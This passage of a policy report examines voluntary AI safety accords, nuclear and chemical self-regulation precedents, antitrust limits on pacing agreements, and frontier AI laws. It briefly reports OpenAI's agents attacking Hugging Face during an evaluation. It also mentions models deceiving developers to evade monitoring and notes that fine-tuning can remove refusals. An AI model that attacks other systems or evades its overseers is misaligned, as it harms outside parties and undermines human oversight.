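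Anthropic may have influenced the accord, since the president backed embedded evaluators after Amodei had proposed them. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the companies that agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. If those auditors can see more than the companies choose to show them, a careful developer's example will have changed what companies graded D+ and F do, although it took the White House to make that happen. Otherwise, the least careful developers will have copied another document without adopting the practice it describes.

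### Whether a careful newcomer speeds up the race

A careful developer has to be in the industry to set this kind of example, but its presence may also speed the industry up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Rivals that want to keep up with Anthropic therefore have to speed up, even though Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still conducting the study.

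Under the formula for total risk, a small change in other developers' risk can determine whether a careful newcomer raises or lowers the total. Suppose a newcomer with a 1% annual risk joins four developers with 5% each.

| What happens when the newcomer joins | Total risk |
|---|---|
| It stays out, and the four carry on at 5% | 18.5% |
| It joins, and the four stay at 5% | 19.4% |
| It joins, and its example cuts their risk to 4.5% | 17.7% |
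| It joins, and competition raises their risk to 5.5% | 21.0% |

To make up for its own risk, the newcomer only has to lower each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.8%. If it raised each rival's risk by the same amount, its entry would be harmful even if it were very careful. Nobody can measure changes this small, so people who are confident about either result are relying on their judgement of how companies behave.

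Defenders of the newcomer reply that its researchers and investors would otherwise have gone to another developer. If the newcomer replaces a fifth developer with a 5% risk, it lowers the total risk from 22.6% to 19.4% without influencing anyone. This reply is convincing only if investors would have funded a fifth developer anyway.

A careful developer can also try not to help others accelerate. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in METR's study partly on the grounds that the details could show others how to go faster. Secrecy makes Anthropic's methods harder to copy, but its rivals can still see its products and feel pressure to match them. That pressure is a stronger argument against entering the race than against staying in it, because if a developer leaves after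 several years, the industry loses its safeguards but its rivals will still know what it showed to be possible.

### Whether a good reputation reassures regulators too much

Governments may conclude from one company's good conduct that the industry can regulate itself. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick with self-regulation for the largest developers. But an evaluator at Anthropic can't tell the government anything about how DeepSeek or Mistral protects its models.

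Anthropic's reputation may not have caused this policy, because the president also has economic reasons to leave a booming industry alone. Openness can alarm people as well as reassure them. METR published its doubts about whether Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold, and Boise State Public Radio reports that its findings on faster development raised concern about AI that builds its own successors.

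How much a careful developer reassures regulators therefore depends on what it tells them. It would do harm by saying that its own evaluators are enough, but would strengthen the case for a common rule by saying that they can't examine its rivals' systems. Transluce says that its assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. Williams and Freund argued in March that Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation, since it had cited the lack of collective action to justify weakening its own policy. Amodei has since asked for binding legislation.

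### Whether rivals copy the weakening too

Companies that took Anthropic's framework as a model may also follow Anthropic when it weakens that framework. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the end of Anthropic's promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. These companies might do so without adding the risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

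They defend Anthropic by arguing that its alternatives were worse. If it had kept the promise, it would either have fallen behind when it had to pause or have relied on the exception for careless competitors. Relying on the exception would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest admission to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

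The admission does the most good if rivals also copy the new parts of the policy. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why it decided to go ahead and cover some models it uses only internally. In March no other frontier developer published its reasoning in such a structured way. Williams and Freund also encourage other companies to adopt Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar. If several did, an improvement at one could spread to the rest, but the promise wouldn't help with the expensive safeguards that companies have so far been least willing to copy.

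## Agreements among developers to hold one another to a standard

A company may accept an expensive safeguard if its competitors have to pay for it too. Developers could arrange this without waiting for a law, by agreeing on a standard and checking that everyone keeps to it. Such an agreement reduces the risk from the least careful developers only if they join, the others can see whether they comply, and a breach costs them more than it saves.

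But a company can leave a voluntary agreement. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would save a company $50 million and that the other members have a 50% chance of noticing. A fine of more than $100 million would make skipping it a bad bet. If the company would lose only $20 million by leaving, though, it will leave instead of paying the fine. Members therefore comply only if:

g < d × min(s, b)

Here g is what a company gains from a breach, d is the chance that the others detect it, s is the penalty, and b is what the company would lose by leaving. Once s exceeds b, raising it further achieves nothing, because the company would leave rather than accept the penalty. So an agreement can bind careless companies only if staying outside it puts them at a serious disadvantage. Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, and only one of them created such a disadvantage.

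### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to their fear that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against every plant. They also had a financial reason to worry about one another, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute to compensation after a very large accident at any reactor.

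INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other nuclear companies, who spend a couple of weeks watching how people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, where a bad rating is embarrassing.

Embarrassment wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut down the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and senior executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on having a regulator behind it. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered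 its ratings when setting premiums. A company that left would have had trouble insuring its plants and would have attracted the regulator's attention, so b was very large.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to around one a year by the early 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and there were no American operators outside INPO for comparison.

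### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to take part. They promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. For years, though, members assessed their own progress and didn't have to let inspectors in, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

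In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved faster than non-members. They used a federal register of toxic releases to follow thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand, and they improved more slowly than non-members after joining.

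This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Responsible Care improved its members' performance, though it doesn't prove that the programme made any of them worse. Companies chose whether to belong to the association, and those that did may have had other reasons for improving slowly. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for the reputation and then did little because there was no penalty for it.

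Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution harms its neighbours. So an agreement without penalties may still spread know-how that members want for their own sake. That would help with AI accidents that hurt the developer, but do much less about harm to outsiders.

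### Why one worked better than the other

INPO had inspectors, ratings that competitors' chief executives could see, an insurer and a regulator. Responsible Care had none of these to enforce its codes in its first decade. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were also local monopolies, so a company could show a visiting team its weaknesses without losing customers to the visitors' employers. Outsiders can also see that a nuclear reactor exists, but they may not know about an AI model until its developer announces it.

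A disaster at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as with the nuclear operators. In most other respects, AI developers are in a position closer to that of the chemical companies, or a worse one.

| Agreement | Who stayed out | Who checks | What a company risks by breaking it or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No US nuclear operator | Inspectors, including other companies' staff | Insurance, the regulator's trust and its executives' standing |
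| Responsible Care, first decade | Many smaller chemical companies | Mostly the companies themselves | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments | DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, among others | No designated inspector | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum | xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers | No public system of inspection | Access to shared information |
| White House Accord | Mistral and the Chinese developers, among others | An auditor that each company hires | Bad publicity and the president's goodwill |

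### Promises in Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), three of the five lowest-scoring companies in the *AI Safety Index*, so getting careless developers to join was not the main problem. By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Z.ai still hadn't published a framework, and it has faced no visible penalty. So many companies may have signed because they could break the promise without consequences.

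The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which leading developers cooperate on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent research through a safety fund. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information, but it has published few details of how this works. Members can use the Forum to learn about flaws they would want to fix anyway. But it has no ratings like INPO's, and a company that finds its expectations a burden can choose not to belong.

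### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

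The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorses the request and points out that it concerns preparing mechanisms for later use. Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies must coordinate to survive it. The statement can't bind any employer, but it is valuable as testimony. The people who signed it would have to do the slowing, and they described intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is premise 3.

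Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the request into a three-step plan, beginning with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI then promised. He also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, taking enough time to test and secure their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train successors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such coordination, stresses that he did not propose a halt or moratorium. He asked the government to take part in the discussions, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver to allow them.

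Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, later said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But none of the four companies has published an agreement that specifies how fast is too fast, who would measure it, or what would happen to a company that went faster, so a company that agrees with the proposal has nothing specific to comply with.

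The proposal also leaves out Chinese developers, who matter to the argument. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, which objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, and Amodei's essay did say that he wanted to widen the American lead. Still, the objection holds for misuse. If the leading American companies slowed down by six months and Chinese open-weight developers didn't, the Chinese developers' lag of four to eight months might nearly vanish, and defenders would have less warning. The slowdown could help more against loss of control, since the companies slowing down have the most capable systems.

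### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a short document with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the document's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that break into other systems.

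The Accord reaches further down the industry than the slowdown proposal because Meta signed it. But xAI is the only signatory among the five lowest-scoring companies in the *AI Safety Index*, and the other four are not American. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign either.

The Accord is weak on checking whether companies comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company chooses its own, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. The auditor reports to the company's board, whereas INPO presented its ratings to the heads of all the other companies. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards. If they also compared audit results at those meetings, the arrangement would be much closer to INPO's.

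The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that lied to the public about keeping its promises might face a deception case under consumer protection law, but that would punish the lie, not the missing safeguard. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the president's support for "self-policing" with his June order setting up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Nuclear operators knew that the regulator would step in if INPO failed, whereas the president has told AI companies that he would rather not intervene.

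Officials followed up on 3 December by meeting the six companies and announcing deadlines, Reuters reported. Each company is due to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about that time. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments were, at least on whether the auditors exist, but they don't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

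### What American antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on anything risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop them from conspiring against their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table gives Felstead's assessment of what AI developers might do together.

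| What the developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test one another's models, report incidents or share safety methods | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans while sharing safety research | Risky, because it can help them coordinate without a formal agreement |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |
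| Agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers | Illegal per se |
| Agree to pause development or delay releases | At serious risk of being illegal per se, as a restriction of output |

The agreement that would do most to slow a race is therefore among the most legally risky to sign. It might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case about engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price, the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition would endanger the public, and AI companies would be making a similar argument.

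The antitrust risk depends on how the agreement is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have adequate precautions. Felstead compares four versions. If each company decides for itself to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among the companies to stop carries considerable risk. If each company instead signs separately with the same auditor, and the auditor tells all of them to stop when one fails, the result still looks like a joint restriction of output, although independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

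Amodei's proposal led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of everyone who pays for those services. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs claim the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the agreement began with the employees' statement in July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

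The subscribers may find this hard to prove. Courts have held that competitors who merely act alike haven't made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is far less than signing a contract. The subscribers would probably also need evidence that they missed out on something better. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case against Google that failed because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies win, and a real pacing agreement would be easier to challenge than a few posts.

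### Proposed safe harbours

Most of the proposals build on existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research under a contract. Companies that notify the government also owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. The act would probably cover joint testing, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

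Since 2015, a cybersecurity law has given companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help prevent or investigate risks from frontier models. The government could still sue to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Regulators could act without Congress. Until they withdrew them in December 2024, their guidelines described "safety zones" for cooperation, such as joint research where at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Regulators asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old zones wouldn't have helped much, because a pause among all the leading developers leaves few independent rivals. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue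 over a particular plan, but the department may decline to answer. Neither its answer nor new guidelines would prevent a private lawsuit like the one in September.

Officials are sceptical that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for regulation, because the combination could shut out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption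 because the law doesn't forbid it.

The sceptics are probably right about sharing test results and warnings, and Altman and Lehane agree that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver to begin. But that doesn't mean companies may agree on how fast to develop AI. The government's 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which several of the sceptics cite, concerned technical information and doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that companies have since asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needs special protection.

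Ferguson's worry about shutting out competitors applies most to the kind of agreement most likely to work. INPO could put pressure on careless operators because they had so much to lose outside it. If the largest AI developers gained similar power, by persuading cloud providers or insurers to refuse anyone who failed their tests, they could use it against a reckless company or a promising one. If such an agreement were exempted, someone other than its members would need to set the standard. An exemption would also only permit companies to cooperate. Mistral or DeepSeek could still decline, and an American exemption would give neither of them a reason to join.

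## Laws that set a minimum for every developer

A law applies to Mistral and DeepSeek whether or not they agree to it, at least where they do business. It also changes what a safeguard costs the developers that would have adopted it anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year, and a developer that adopts it alone also loses $200 million of business to rivals that do without it. Its care costs $250 million. If a law makes all of those rivals adopt the safeguard too, the developer keeps the business and its care costs only $50 million. More generally:

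Cost of care = c + (1 − k)a

Here c is the direct cost of the safeguard, a is the business a developer would lose by adopting it alone, and k is the share of that business that would have gone to rivals the law covers. If k is 0.75, being careful costs the developer $100 million, because it still loses business to rivals the law doesn't cover.

Coverage matters even more for total risk, because covering one careless developer can lower it more than covering several safer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have a 5% annual risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% risk, for a total of 34.8%. A law that reached only the first four and cut each one's risk to 1% would lower the total to 23.2%. A law that reached only the fifth and cut its risk to 1% would lower the total to 19.4%.

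### What four laws require

The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws set rules for developers of the largest general-purpose models. All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. The state laws add a test of annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
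|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
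| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document it, summarise its training data and give information to companies that build on it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both companies.

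California's law mainly requires disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shows that a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents.

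New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted its own law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because leading developers will offer their models in all three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit required in Illinois as a step from disclosure to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report with redactions.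 These terms are stricter than those of the White House Accord, which lets each company choose how it is examined.

#### A minimum of disclosure

None of the three state laws specifies how safe a model must be. Each requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and penalizes them for breaking them. A developer could promise very little, keep that promise, and pass an Illinois audit. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each additional promise is another one the developer can be penalized for breaking, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend vague wording.

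There has already been a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misunderstood when the requirement applied.

California sets a stricter baseline than some companies' frameworks in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information found in a library book, but it can't argue that its model adds little risk because a rival's model already gives out the same information. This rule only affects what counts as a catastrophic risk, and the developer still decides which safeguards that risk calls for.

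The rules on incidents also leave a lot out. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability and hurt nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether the law required a report. The EU has a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind, and legislators didn't adapt the definition when they added rules for models. Near misses are often a regulator's best warning, and a definition based on harm already done will miss many of them.

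#### Penalties and enforcement

A company can leave a voluntary agreement when a penalty costs more than membership is worth, but it can escape a law only by leaving the market, which few large developers would do to avoid paying for a safeguard. The size of the fine therefore matters more under a law. In the earlier example, where skipping a safeguard saves $50 million and has a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter a breach. The EU could impose such a fine on a company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

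California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter that breach even if the state were certain to notice it, unless the breach counted as many separate violations. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may cost a company more than the fine, but companies that are under no such law face them too.

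There has been little enforcement to judge these laws by. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties in court, so a breach that the office doesn't pursue carries no penalty under that law.

#### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

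Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

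A single federal minimum could be better than three state laws because it would reach developers in every state and could set larger fines. California's SB 53 already lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state recognises as equally strict. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written in June 2025, warns that Congress might instead require some basic disclosure and forbid the states to ask for more. That would remove Illinois's audit requirement, for instance. Pre-emption could raise or lower the minimum, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. The administration has so far preferred voluntary measures such as the White House Accord.

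### Who falls outside

The laws leave gaps at each of their boundaries, and some of the least careful developers are in those gaps.

The revenue test is the clearest case. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, six clearly have revenue above $500 million when affiliates are included: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI. The affiliate rule matters for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX and has an F in the index. Z.ai is well below the line, with revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) in 2024, the latest full year in its 2026 listing prospectus. Mistral and DeepSeek are private, so outsiders can only estimate their revenue. On the index's scale from 0 to 4, the six average 1.63 and the other three 0.56. The index rewards disclosure, so these scores somewhat exaggerate the difference. Still, the companies most likely to escape the main duties in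 the three states are mostly the ones with the worst grades.

Some of the six could escape the laws through the compute test, since developers often don't say how much compute they used. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters a model uses at each step, times the amount of text it was trained on. For DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

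Newer models are larger, but developers also learn to do more with the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took a leader 10²⁶ operations would take a follower 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and the requirement would fall below even the EU threshold after a little more than two years. A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability and miss the later ones, which are the subject of premise 2. Distillation makes this worse if the law doesn't count the computing that went into the leader's model. SB 53 counts training and later modifications but doesn't mention the model that supplied the answers.

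#### People who modify someone else's model

A small amount of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can be enough to remove an open-weight model's refusals. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet its threshold. Someone who removes the safeguards from another company's frontier model hasn't done that, so the law's main provisions don't seem to apply to them. The EU treats a person who modifies a model as its developer only in some cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

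Closing this gap by regulating every fine-tuner would be hard, because most of them are researchers and small businesses adapting models for harmless purposes. A law requiring the original developer to make safeguards hard to remove would be easier to enforce, but no one knows how to meet that requirement.

#### Foreign developers

The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it covers Mistral, the French company with the lowest score in the index. But regulators can do much less about a Chinese company that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe. They would struggle to collect a fine, and if they ordered the company to withdraw the model, people would already have copies.

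American states have the same difficulty. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer with no office, staff or customers in Illinois could ignore the law. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in June 2026 the federal government told one domestic company, Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. A few weeks later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights.

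A law can put pressure on a foreign developer in proportion to the business that developer could lose where the law applies. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services in Europe and the United States, so a large fine or a ban there would cost it money.

#### Models that never reach the public

The attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, so rules that apply only once a company releases a product would have come too late. The American laws handle this better than the European one. California and Illinois require large developers' frameworks to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The AI Act's duties depend on a model being on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that a developer may not be covered if it uses a model only for internal processes, no product depends on the model, and the model doesn't affect people's rights. A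 company could use such a model to automate research for months.

The state laws still leave gaps for smaller developers. A company with under $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model in secret doesn't have to send California any summary of its internal risks. It does have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so it faces no penalty under the law if it fails to report one.

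### When a rule reaches only one company in the chain

It also matters which companies a law covers when more than one contributes to a single product. A company might adapt another company's general-purpose model into software that summarises doctors' notes, then sell it to a hospital. Both companies can make the software safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of them.

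In the simplest version, the upstream developer puts in safety effort u and the downstream company then adds v, so that the finished product has safety S = u + v. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals S. Each company's costs rise with the square of its effort, because each further improvement is harder than the last. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Upstream: S/2 − u²

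Downstream: S/2 − v²

Each company does best with an effort of 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the downstream company to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.38, a level the product already exceeds. The upstream developer can then stop working on safety altogether, because the downstream company will have to reach 0.38 on its own.

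1. The upstream developer's share of revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but it no longer has any costs. Its profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19.
2. The downstream company gets 0.19 and spends 0.38², or about 0.144. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in business and does the work.
3. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the upstream developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it continues as before. The table shows the results of other rules, calculated with the same formulas.

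| Rule | Upstream effort | Downstream effort | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream minimum of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream minimum of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Upstream minimum of 0.5 and downstream minimum of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

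A strict rule on the downstream company alone makes the product much safer, but the upstream developer does just enough to keep its partner in business and takes all the profit. With adequate minimums on both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than with no rule.

The companies wouldn't reach this outcome by themselves. If the upstream developer voluntarily raised its effort to 0.5, the downstream company would earn 0.313 by keeping its own effort at 0.25, but only 0.25 by matching the increase. The upstream developer would then end up worse off than before. Laufer and colleagues call the law a commitment device because it lets each company invest knowing that the other must too. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

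Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, a weak minimum on the downstream company can lower safety under any split that gives both companies some of the revenue. In their worked example, where the companies also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. They also solved nearly 50,000 cases in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Minimums again backfired when they were just below the level the companies would have reached anyway, and the rules that benefited both companies burdened them about equally.

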